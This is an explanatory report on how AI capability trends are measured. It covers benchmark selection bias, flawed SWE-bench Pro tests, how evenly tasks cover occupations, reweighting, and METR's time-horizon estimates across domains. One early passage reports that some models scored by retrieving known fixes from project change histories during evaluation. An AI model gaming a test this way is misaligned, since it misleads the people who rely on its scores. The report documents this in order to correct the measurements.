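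The first audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. The audit of SWE-bench Pro screened every task, and human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was a test that could let an incomplete fix pass.

Not counting those lenient tasks, about a quarter of SWE-bench Pro's tasks have faults that can make correct solutions fail. A model working only from the task description should therefore score at most about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. Models may have guessed, remembered or looked up the missing requirements, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. A separate audit by a forum user, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the maximum score between 76% and 85%.

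Some models looked answers up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Cursor, which sells a competing model, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

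The model got about 55 of its 87 points with retrieved fixes but lost only 14 when it couldn't look them up, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself. If copying added 14 points to the latest score on SWE-bench Pro and nothing to the first, then without copying the score would have risen by 43 points in eight months instead of 57. This estimate is rough because it combines different test conditions, and because blocking look-ups doesn't remove what a model memorized in training. But it suggests that most of the rise was real progress on this kind of programming task.

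METR's suite is less exposed to contamination than the Epoch Capabilities Index, because only 34 of METR's tasks are public, while the index's method pools published benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

### Replacement and reporting

Developers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one of the same kind. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center moved its public dashboard from SWE-Bench Verified to Pro because models were approaching the ceiling on Verified. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the problem is structural, because models saturate benchmarks as they improve, and replacing those benchmarks takes scarce human judgment.

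Replacement lowers the measured level for a while, because models start near the bottom of the new benchmark. It can also make the slope of a pooled index too steep. Suppose an index begins with one benchmark in a fast domain and one in a slow domain. The fast one saturates and developers add two successors, one after the other, while the slow one remains usable. Three of the index's four benchmarks now come from the fast domain, an unplanned change in weighting that is a form of composition drift.

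AI companies also influence the selection, by paying for benchmarks and by choosing which scores to publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares nine benchmarks that at least one major AI company had reported with ten that none had. Google DeepMind paid for the paper, which sets out the method behind Epoch's index. All the benchmarks were from 2024 or later, so that their difficulty would be similar. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about two and a half months of progress. On the paper's conversion to METR's scale, it makes a time horizon about 56% longer.

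The gap was not statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random, they got a gap at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Also, whether a company reports a benchmark may not show whether it trained for it. And the test compares levels, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

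They also dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the trend 100 times. The slope stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, which corresponds to doubling times of roughly 3.5 to 5.2 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on which existing benchmarks are used. But like METR's resampling of its own tasks, it can't show what would happen if the missing kinds of work were included.

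### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Some developers deliberately select tasks that current models can't do. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went to expert reviewers. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Early scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues say these scores are low "partially by design", and that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

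This filter lowers the measured level of capability, and it can also make later progress look too fast. Suppose two models are equally capable, and each can answer half of a large pool of questions. A developer keeps only the questions that model A fails. If model B can answer 30% of those, a chart will show a rise from 0% to 30%, even though the models differ only in which questions they get wrong. The distortion is greatest between the models used for filtering and the next ones tested, so it is safer to start the trend with models that had no part in the selection.

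The ARC benchmarks similarly select whole types of task that should be easy for humans and hard for AI. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, and tried to exclude any that a computer could solve by brute force. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% on the newer test as mostly noise, so a first score of 3% gives almost no information about a model's general level, and a later rise can look dramatic. By the end of 2025, the winner of a public competition had reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

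Selecting tasks that models fail and selecting tasks where progress is expected can both make the slope too steep, so the first doesn't cancel the bias from the second. It can correct an inflated level, but may overcorrect it. METR's rule mildly favors both kinds of task, since it prefers tasks that models can't do yet and may do soon. The preference for tasks that models can't do yet should affect METR's slope less than it would affect a raw score's, because the suite also contains many short tasks that older models could already do.

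### Questions for a benchmark's documentation

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who design benchmarks. Readers who want to know whether a trend applies beyond its tasks can ask similar questions:

- What range of work is the benchmark supposed to represent, and what does it leave out?
- How did the developers get from that range to these particular tasks? If they didn't sample at random, what rule did they use?
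- Which tasks did they reject, and how many because of cost, because no program could score them, or because they expected no model to solve them soon?
- Did they try the tasks on any models before choosing them? If so, those models' scores are a bad starting point for a trend.
- Has anyone checked the scoring on tasks that models pass, as well as on those they fail?
- Could a model have seen the answers in training, or look them up during the test? Are the private tasks different enough from the public ones to reveal overfitting?
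- Who paid for the benchmark, and do AI companies use it to advertise their models?
- When the developers replaced tasks, did they run the older models on the new ones?

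## Count which kinds of work the tasks cover

Anyone with a benchmark's task list can count how many tasks cover each kind of work and compare the result with the target population, even if the benchmark's documentation doesn't include this breakdown. Zora Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Human Work*, compared the kinds of work covered by 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks with the US labor market. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming and mathematics.

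### Sorting tasks by domain and skill

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford first chose benchmarks in which a model has to work through several steps, leaving out single-step tests such as classifying a sentence. The chosen benchmarks cover office work, fixing software, browsing the web and planning trips, and two cover physical work.

The categories come from the O*NET database. One list sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 domains, such as management, legal work and construction. The other has 41 skills under four headings: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. Each skill groups much narrower activities. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which also uses O*NET, gives the example of compiling financial data for a quarterly budget report. This falls under preparing financial documents, which in turn falls under the general skill of documenting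 and recording information.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then matched the benchmark tasks to both lists, giving each task as many labels as it found relevant. Checking how a company has categorized its expenses, for example, counts as both finance and office support. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new categories. They rarely took more than about 300 tasks from one benchmark, so the model labeled roughly 10,300 of the 72,342 tasks.

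Three graduate students checked 20 tasks per benchmark. They agreed with the model's choice of domain 92% of the time and its choice of skill 93% of the time. These rates may overstate the model's accuracy, because the students graded its labels instead of choosing their own first. Most disagreements came from vague task descriptions. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could be media work or programming.

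Finally, the researchers compared the number of tasks in each domain with the number of people who work in it and with their total pay, calculated as employment times the median wage.

### What the count found

The computer and mathematical domain dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment, according to the study. Three other domains get very few tasks, even though most of their work is digital and therefore within reach of an AI agent. The figures in the first two columns below come from The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, and those in the third come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

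| Domain | Share of mapped tasks | Share of work that is digital | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% | 7.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% | 0.8% |

Management has about a fifth of the tasks that its employment would justify. The shortfall in law is smaller than it seems from the 0.3% figure, because few people work in law. The legal figure is also the least certain of the three, because the model's labels were wrong about 8% of the time. That error rate matters little for a domain with thousands of tasks, but it could easily double or halve the count for one with as few as law.

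The 7.6% figure is probably too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts computer and mathematical occupations at 3.4% of employment in both May 2024 and May 2025. The study's count of 5.2 million workers fits that lower figure, since 5.2 million is 7.6% of a workforce of only 68 million, less than half the actual size. Wang and colleagues may have divided by a narrower total.

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the counts behind the percentages. The study matched 8,622 examples to computer and mathematical work and 676 to management, which employs 11 million people. That gives computing about 27 times as many examples per worker as management, and about 30 times as many per dollar of pay. The 676 management examples are 6.6% of 10,300 tasks, so the 1.4% figure for management must be a share of a different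 total.

The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly, focusing on two of the 41, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", to which the study assigns 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (Far more than 2.4% of people use a computer at work, so that figure must refer to computer work as an activity in its own right.) The benchmarks contain 6,840 examples of "Working with Computers" and none of guiding subordinates or developing teams.

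These counts show how tasks are distributed. Coverage is a simpler measure, the share of categories with at least one task:

coverage = categories with at least one task / all categories in the list

No single benchmark covers half of the domains. GDPval, OpenAI's test of knowledge work, comes closest at 47.8%, and it also covers 58.5% of the skills. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills, which correspond to 13 of 23 domains and 35 of 41 skills. (*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* describes the first figure in each pair as a share of work activities, but 47.8% and 56.5% are exactly 11 and 13 out of 23.)

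A single legal task is enough to make the legal domain "covered", so coverage is easy to achieve and doesn't show whether the tasks are balanced. It also depends on how finely the list divides up work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier paper that also compares agents with O*NET occupations, identifies skills that many computer-based occupations share, such as data analysis, and designs a few representative tasks for each. The paper reports covering 71.9% of the daily tasks in the occupations it considered. Using a list of broad skills gives a high figure, but the same suite would cover a very small share of the 18,796 separate job requirements that the paper counted in O*NET.

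### How much the count can support

Benchmarks of programming, machine learning and computational science supplied only about 3,500 of the tasks that the model labeled, so the figure of 8,622 is too high to be a count of programming tasks. Either the study counted some tasks more than once, or the model labeled thousands of web-browsing and office tasks as computer work because people do them on a computer. This weakens the claim that nearly everything in the benchmarks is programming, but not the claim that programming is overrepresented. Even 3,500 tasks are a third of the total, ten times the domain's 3.4% share of employment.

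The result also depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Because they took at most a few hundred tasks from most benchmarks, a domain's share depends more on how many benchmarks it has than on how large they are. Including five more tests of legal work would have raised law's share several-fold, without any change in how AI companies trained or tested their models. One programming benchmark, ColBench, supplied 860 tasks, 8% of the total, and was one of the two on which the students most often disagreed with the labels.

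A bigger problem for trends is that nobody calculates them from these tasks, and the 43 benchmarks don't include METR's tasks. Auditing METR's chart requires counting METR's own tasks, which takes little time. Software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity all fall within the computer and mathematical domain, so a strict count puts METR's suite in one domain out of 23, or 4%. A more generous count would add science, for the bug in a molecular dynamics simulation, and finance, for the tool that tests trading strategies.

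Those two tasks also show why a label is weak evidence that a task resembles the job. A model can speed up a trading tool without knowing anything about clients, regulation or when to sell. Similarly, if a task labelled "legal" asks a model to find a date in a contract, the label is almost no evidence of how well the model could advise the person signing. Wang and colleagues warn that some tasks in their 43 benchmarks look like real work but need little knowledge of the field or only a narrow set of skills. By their count, 27.0% of tasks need just one skill, and only 8.5% span more than three domains.

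### Whether software skill carries over to other work

A shortage of legal or office tasks may not matter much, because an agent that can write and run programs can use them to merge spreadsheets, search through documents or fill in forms. The habits that get it through a long programming job, such as checking its results and recovering from mistakes, should also help with other work. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering "an incubator" for applying agents to other kinds of work, and predicts that broader benchmarks will follow.

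*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines agent skills that people share on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent skill is a written specification of a task for an agent to carry out. The paper compares these specifications with 17,951 O*NET tasks from 748 occupations and finds that they span nearly the full range of occupations. But most of the contributors are technically sophisticated early adopters, and the specifications show what people want agents to do, not how well the agents do it.

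Wang and colleagues broke agents' recorded attempts into small steps and checked how often agents succeeded at jobs with a given number of steps. Agents did best on self-contained work, such as reasoning or producing a document. They had trouble finding information and coordinating with other people, even when the job had few steps. A programming test with everything supplied in the instructions barely exercises these skills. The comparison is rough because different benchmarks used different models and agent software, and most domains outside computing, business and office work had few complex tasks to compare.

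The disagreement is about what holds agents back in other jobs. Progress in programming should carry over if the main obstacle is staying on track through many steps, but much less of it will if the obstacle is knowing what a client wants or waiting months to find out whether a decision was right. The Decoder mentions vague goals and slow feedback as particular difficulties in management and law. A count of tasks can't show which obstacle matters more.

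The reply is strongest when the target is AI research. US employment is the wrong standard for that target, and a suite with 3.4% computing tasks would measure it poorly. The benchmarks are also less skewed relative to current use of AI agents than relative to US employment. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (requests to run a program or use another outside tool) that agents make through the company's public interface.

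### The make-up of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index includes many more kinds of test than METR's suite does. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks in September 2026. The list has no subject labels, so the grouping below is a judgment based on what each one tests, and some could go in more than one group.

| Kind of test | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
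| Knowledge, language and reading | 17 | MMLU, TriviaQA, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 12 | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 8 | FrontierMath, GSM8K |
| Games, puzzles and visual reasoning | 8 | Chess Puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Professional and office work, including operating a computer | 8 | GDPval, Remote Labor Index, OSWorld |
| Other or unclear | 6 | CL-bench, Lech Mazur Writing |

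Software and mathematics make up 20 of the 59 benchmarks, or about a third. METR's tasks are nearly all software, so this set is more varied, but most of the other benchmarks don't test paid work either. Another 25 consist of exam questions, language tests, games and puzzles. Only eight resemble office or professional jobs, and all eight come from outside leaderboards. Epoch AI began its own testing with benchmarks that were, among other things, "convenient to run", and uses outside ones to cover economically valuable tasks that would be too expensive for it to test.

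METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so any agreement between the index and METR's chart is partly built in, but one benchmark among so many can't account for much of it.

Counting benchmarks doesn't give their weights in the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each benchmark contributes one score per model, however many tasks it has, and that the statistical fit estimates the benchmark's difficulty, its slope α and its noise σ. The slope says how quickly scores rise as models improve. If μ is the score that the fit expects a model to get, the benchmark's information about that model's capability is roughly

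information ≈ α² × μ(1 − μ) / 4σ²

A model's expected score on a benchmark, μ, rises with capability at a rate of αμ(1 − μ), where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch's method assigns the score a variance of 4σ²μ(1 − μ). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance shows how informative the score is about the model's capability: α²μ(1 − μ)/(4σ²). A benchmark is therefore most informative about models that score 50% on it, and only a fifth as informative about a model that scores 95%. Epoch gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test. At the same score and with the same noise, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML.

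The mix of work that the index effectively measures therefore changes along the trend line. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions that the index includes many old benchmarks that models have since saturated, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. These help to place models from 2023 but give little information about the newest ones. For 14 benchmarks, most of them older language tests, the index uses scores that AI developers reported. Without those 14, software and mathematics rise from 34% of the benchmarks to 40%, and professional and office work from 14% to 18%. The list is also growing fast, from 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, to 59 three months later. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data, which keeps the scale consistent but can't fill in scores for tests that old models were never given.

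Epoch publishes separate indices for software and mathematics, but it rescales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The indices can therefore show whether a particular model is unusually good at one subject, but not whether that subject is improving faster than the rest.

### Reweighting the scores

When a suite has tasks in every domain but in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct its average success rate by reweighting. They calculate a success rate for each domain, then average those rates, weighting each domain by its share of the work the suite is meant to represent.

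Suppose a suite has 90 coding tasks, of which a model completes 80%, and 10 office tasks, of which it completes 30%. The plain average is

(90 × 80% + 10 × 30%) / 100 = 75%

If coding is 7.6% of the target and the office tasks stand for all other work, the average becomes

0.076 × 80% + 0.924 × 30% = 33.8%

The model's results are the same in both calculations. The answer depends so heavily on the weights that anyone who reports a reweighted score should say which ones they used. Several defensible choices give different results:

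| What the average is meant to describe | Coding's weight | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The suite itself | 90% | 75% |
| Current agent use, by tool calls | about 50% | 55% |
| Computing and office work only, by pay | 39% | 50% |
| Computing and office work only, by employment | 22% | 41% |
| All US work, by the study's 7.6% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| All US work, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 3.4% | 3.4% | 31.7% |

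It is unclear whether computing has 7.6% or 3.4% of employment, but the difference changes the result by only two points. Weighting by pay instead of employment changes it by nine points.

Reweighting changes measured progress too. If the next model completes 95% of the coding tasks and 35% of the office tasks, the plain average rises by 14 points, to 89%. The average that gives coding a 7.6% weight rises by only about 6 points, to 39.6%.

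Reweighting makes the average much less precise. The 30% for office work rests on three successes in ten tasks, and one more success would raise the reweighted average by more than nine points. Its standard error is about 13 points, compared with 4 for the plain average. The suite's 100 tasks therefore give about as precise an estimate as 12 well-distributed ones. With 7 coding tasks and 93 office tasks, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, so adding tasks in the neglected domains improves the estimate in a way that reweighting alone can't.

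Reweighting also magnifies any fault in a domain's few tasks. If all ten office tasks involve spreadsheets, success with spreadsheets counts as success at nursing, teaching and driving. To reweight a time horizon, researchers would also need office tasks of many lengths.

### Domains with no tasks

Reweighting multiplies each domain's success rate by its weight in the target. It can't account for a domain with no tasks, because that domain has no success rate to multiply.

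Without an assumption about the missing domains, one can calculate only a range for the model's average across the target. Suppose the suite has only coding tasks, the model completes 80% of them, and coding is 7.6% of the target. If the model would fail at everything else, its true average is 0.076 × 80%, or 6.1%. If it would succeed at everything else, the average is 6.1% + 92.4%, or 98.5%. Testing it on another thousand coding tasks would barely narrow that range.

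Analysts sometimes drop the missing domains and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 100%. This method produces a single number, but it assumes that the model does as well on the untested work as on the tested work. For a suite that is all code, the result is the original 80%.

METR's suite is close to this case, so the same reasoning applies to its doubling time. Suppose software is 7.6% of the target work and the time horizon on software tasks doubles every 4 months, while the average rate for all other work is between one doubling every 4 months and one every 20 months. The doubling time for work as a whole could then be anything from 4 to about 15 months.

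## Fit the same trend in other domains

Researchers can try to narrow the range of 4 to 15 months by estimating time horizons in other domains and comparing the slopes. METR tried this in July 2025, almost entirely with data others had already published. It chose nine benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It also used records of how far Teslas drive themselves before the driver takes over.

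### Estimating a horizon from published scores

The calculation starts from the same curve as METR's main chart and adds a term for guessing. In its standard form, the curve becomes

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here c is the chance of getting the task right by guessing. It is 1/4 for a question with four choices, zero for a free-response question, and 1/1000 for the AIME mathematics exam, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Without this term, a model that guessed on every four-choice question would get credit for a quarter of them, no matter how long those questions take people.

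Each model has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness b. If a benchmark has published scores for single tasks or for several levels of difficulty, METR chooses the pair of values that makes those scores most probable (maximum likelihood). Suppose a model solves 90% of the programming problems that take people 8 minutes and 50% of those that take 40 minutes. Its horizon is 40 minutes. The odds of success fall from 9:1 to 1:1 as the length rises fivefold, so b is ln 9 / ln 5, or about 1.4. The curve predicts 72% on 20-minute problems, and a published score for those would test the fit.

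Many leaderboards give only a total score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. In these cases METR assumes the steepness is the same as on its own suite, where β averages about 0.6. At that value, the odds of failure increase by a factor of about 1.8 (e^0.6) each time task length doubles. METR then finds the horizon at which the curve's predicted average matches the model's score.

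The assumption has a large effect on the result. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 2 minutes, there is no guessing, and the best score rises from 50% to 80% in a year:

| True steepness (β) | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 minutes | 49 minutes | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.2 months |
| 1.2 | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 10.4 months |

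The scores are identical in all three rows. If β is 1.2 but an analyst assumes 0.6, the horizon will seem to double twice as fast as it does.

METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks where it also had detailed scores. On its own suite, the shortcut's horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. This agreement is encouraging, but the shortcut's assumed steepness came from the same suite. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true steepness is much higher than the assumed 0.6. There, the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a high total score, a much longer horizon than the detailed data supported, and it overestimated how fast horizons grew overall.

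The trend line in this study can bend, unlike the straight line on METR's main chart. METR calculates each benchmark's doubling time over the period when the trend line is within that benchmark's range of task lengths. These periods differ between benchmarks, so two domains can show different doubling times because one was measured over an earlier period of AI progress.

### Where the task lengths come from

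METR's suite has timed attempts for most of its tasks. Much of the data for the other benchmarks is rougher, and some of it comes from Thomas Kwa's own experience.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | Kwa's approximate times when he practiced for job interviews |
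| MATH | competition mathematics | Kwa's times on a sample of problems |
| Mock AIME | a harder mathematics exam | Kwa's estimate of how to divide the exam's 180 minutes |
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | operating a computer by its screen | length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | published traces |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |
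| RLBench | simulated robot tasks | length of demonstrations |

When people often fail a task, METR divides the time it takes them by the share who succeed. This gives the total time people would be expected to spend if they tried the task one after another until someone solved it. People solved 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR increased the length of every OSWorld task by 38%. It didn't make this adjustment on its own suite, where many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as not trying hard. As a result, the suite's horizons may look a little short compared with the others.

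The adjustment matters most on the AIME. Kwa assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes compared with 5. He then estimated how often a strong test-taker would get each question right, from 98% on the first to 10% on the last. If the last question is also the longest, it counts as a four-hour task after the adjustment. On these assumptions no question takes people more than about 24 minutes, so a 100-minute horizon on this exam doesn't mean that a model can solve questions that take people 100 minutes.

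An error that multiplies every length by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. An error in the ratio of long lengths to short ones changes the doubling time too. Kwa roughly estimates that an easy LiveCodeBench problem takes 8 minutes, a medium one 20 and a hard one 40, and he isn't very confident in these figures. For success to fall off with length at the same rate as on METR's own suite, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones instead of five times. Kwa thinks that is unlikely. If it were true, each doubling measured with his estimates would actually be about 2.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be less than half the published figure.

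*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), looked for similar errors in METR's main chart. Allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guessed lengths changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the hard tasks would look too short, which would compress the scale of task lengths and could make the doubling time wrong. The result is reassuring about METR's own suite, but it doesn't extend to benchmarks whose task lengths are one person's estimates.

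The benchmarks also use different people as the standard. SWE-bench Verified uses an engineer who already knows the code, while METR uses contractors who start with no context. Since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, the same fix could count as 10 minutes on one benchmark and 50 minutes to three hours on another. A two- or threefold difference in level between these domains therefore means very little.

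### What METR found in mid-2025

Time horizons and their growth rates were similar across software, mathematics and science questions. In METR's main summary, the best models had horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes in these domains, doubling every 2 to 6 months. METR's own suite was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that had doubled about every 4 months since 2024. Mathematics was among the fastest, with the Mock AIME horizon doubling roughly every 3 months.

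This is fairly good evidence that METR didn't choose programming tasks on which AI progress was unusually fast. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the mathematics and science tests share many of the suite's features, including complete questions given in text and answers that a program can check.

Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, which puts them between half a minute and five minutes. They were growing at a similar rate, so METR estimated computer use was about two years behind.

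One possible explanation is that models click inaccurately. OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, often after the model had planned the right steps. If that were the only problem, better clicking could close the gap in much less than two years. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot.

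Some of the gap may also come from how the human completion times were measured. OSWorld's task lengths come from demonstrations, and people who already know how to do a task will demonstrate it quickly. If the demonstrators were as much faster than newcomers as METR's maintainers were, correcting for their speed would shrink the gap by a factor of 5 to 18. Even the largest correction would leave computer use 2 to 6 times behind.

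The estimate that computer use was improving as fast as software is less certain than the gap itself. METR had only total scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume the steepness, and it says its uncertainty about this benchmark is high. The first item on its list of future experiments is to get task-by-task results for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench. Leaderboards also mix models running on different software, and some OSWorld entries use a small second model to find things on the screen, so part of the measured progress may come from the software or the second model.

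#### Driving

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a separate method for this estimate, starting with the average distance between disengagements (moments when the driver takes over) from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two equally.

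If disengagements are equally likely at every moment and come once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of 69 minutes.

Roads vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all driving time is on hard routes, with one disengagement an hour, and half is on easy routes, with one every ten hours. The average is one every 1.8 hours, and METR's formula gives a horizon of 1.26 hours. But if each drive stays on one kind of route, half of all drives would last 1.8 hours or more without a disengagement. If the mix of routes stays the same over time, this error affects the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. METR raises the related concern that people may turn the software on only where they expect it to work.

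A larger problem is that Tesla probably isn't the leader. METR believes Waymo's robotaxis are far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. METR therefore tracks one company's product here, rather than the best model at each date as it does in the other domains. The 20-month figure is a reasonable estimate for that product, but it doesn't measure the speed of self-driving research.

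METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but this is weak evidence that growth was exponential in the slow domains. At 0.6 doublings a year, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years. After a year and a half, it would have grown 1.9-fold if growth were exponential and about 2.2-fold if it were linear, a difference that is hard to see in noisy data.

### When a time horizon is meaningful

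A horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR tests this with β, which measures how much a model's odds of failure rise as tasks get longer. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it have a β below 0.25, which means that doubling the task length raises their odds of failure by less than 28%.

Video questions fail the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop of only 14 points for videos at least 15 times longer. Extrapolating this decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, though the benchmark's longest videos last only about an hour.

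Long videos might simply contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling that amount still made almost no difference, lowering the score by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR thinks this is because questions about long videos take about as many steps as questions about short ones. People can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length isn't a good measure of how long they take to answer.

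Price predicts a model's success no better than video length does. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, though one might expect expensive jobs to be harder. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks. METR recommends reporting how much a model earns on SWE-Lancer, or its plain success rate, instead of inventing a "task value horizon".

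The link between a question's length and its difficulty can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model gets nearly everything right, its few remaining errors may be due more to badly written questions than to length.

*Think Fast* (2026) runs the same check on a much broader set of tests. For a typical pairing of a model and a benchmark, β is 1.03, so the odds of failure rise about 2.8-fold with each doubling of human time. Where β is close to zero, the calculated horizon is mostly noise. The paper also measures a question's length by how much text o3-mini needed to reason through it, but this predicts difficulty less well than human time does (a typical β of 0.64).

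The tasks must also be single pieces of work. As METR points out, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. In a long debugging job, by contrast, each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Driving is in between, because nobody can split up a journey, but the second hour usually requires the same skills as the first.

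Even a good fit doesn't explain why models fail more on longer tasks. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, and later concluded that the chance falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve can't show such a decline. Similarly, in the Tesla example, disengagements become rarer as drives go on only because the drives on hard routes have already ended. Researchers have to run the same task many times to separate a falling risk within tasks from differences between them. The distinction matters to users because, even if two domains have equal horizons, a model might fail at random in one, where trying again would help, and always fail on the same half of the tasks in the other.

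### How much the agreement between domains proves

METR acknowledges that its nine benchmarks may come mainly from domains where developers expected progress. The study could therefore have the same bias it is meant to test for, because benchmarks from fast-improving domains would show similar trends even if AI were improving slowly at other work.

The driving data are the only series in the study that doesn't come from a benchmark. They come from customers' use of a product, and they show the slowest progress. This could be because benchmarks favor domains where progress is fast, because driving is unusually hard, or because Tesla is a poor guide to the best systems. One series isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it does show that a 4-month doubling time isn't universal.

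METR also expects every benchmark to be easier than the real work in its domain, but it doesn't know how large the gap is, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. It has very little information about domains where models are far behind. Computer use is its only example, so it can't say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

Long forecasts depend heavily on how fast the horizon doubles in each domain. METR suggests that even domains where AI can replace people only for seconds or minutes may reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. A horizon that starts at two minutes and doubles every 6 months will reach about 34 hours in five years, or roughly four working days. If it doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's self-driving horizon did, it will reach 16 minutes.

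The study narrows the range of 4 to 15 months at one end. For work that is mostly self-contained text problems with checkable answers, about 4 months was a fair estimate for 2024 and early 2025. The range hardly changes for paid work as a whole, because the nine benchmarks include no test of law, finance, management or nursing. They therefore give no rates for the domains that count most toward an estimate for paid work as a whole.

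### Figures since mid-2025

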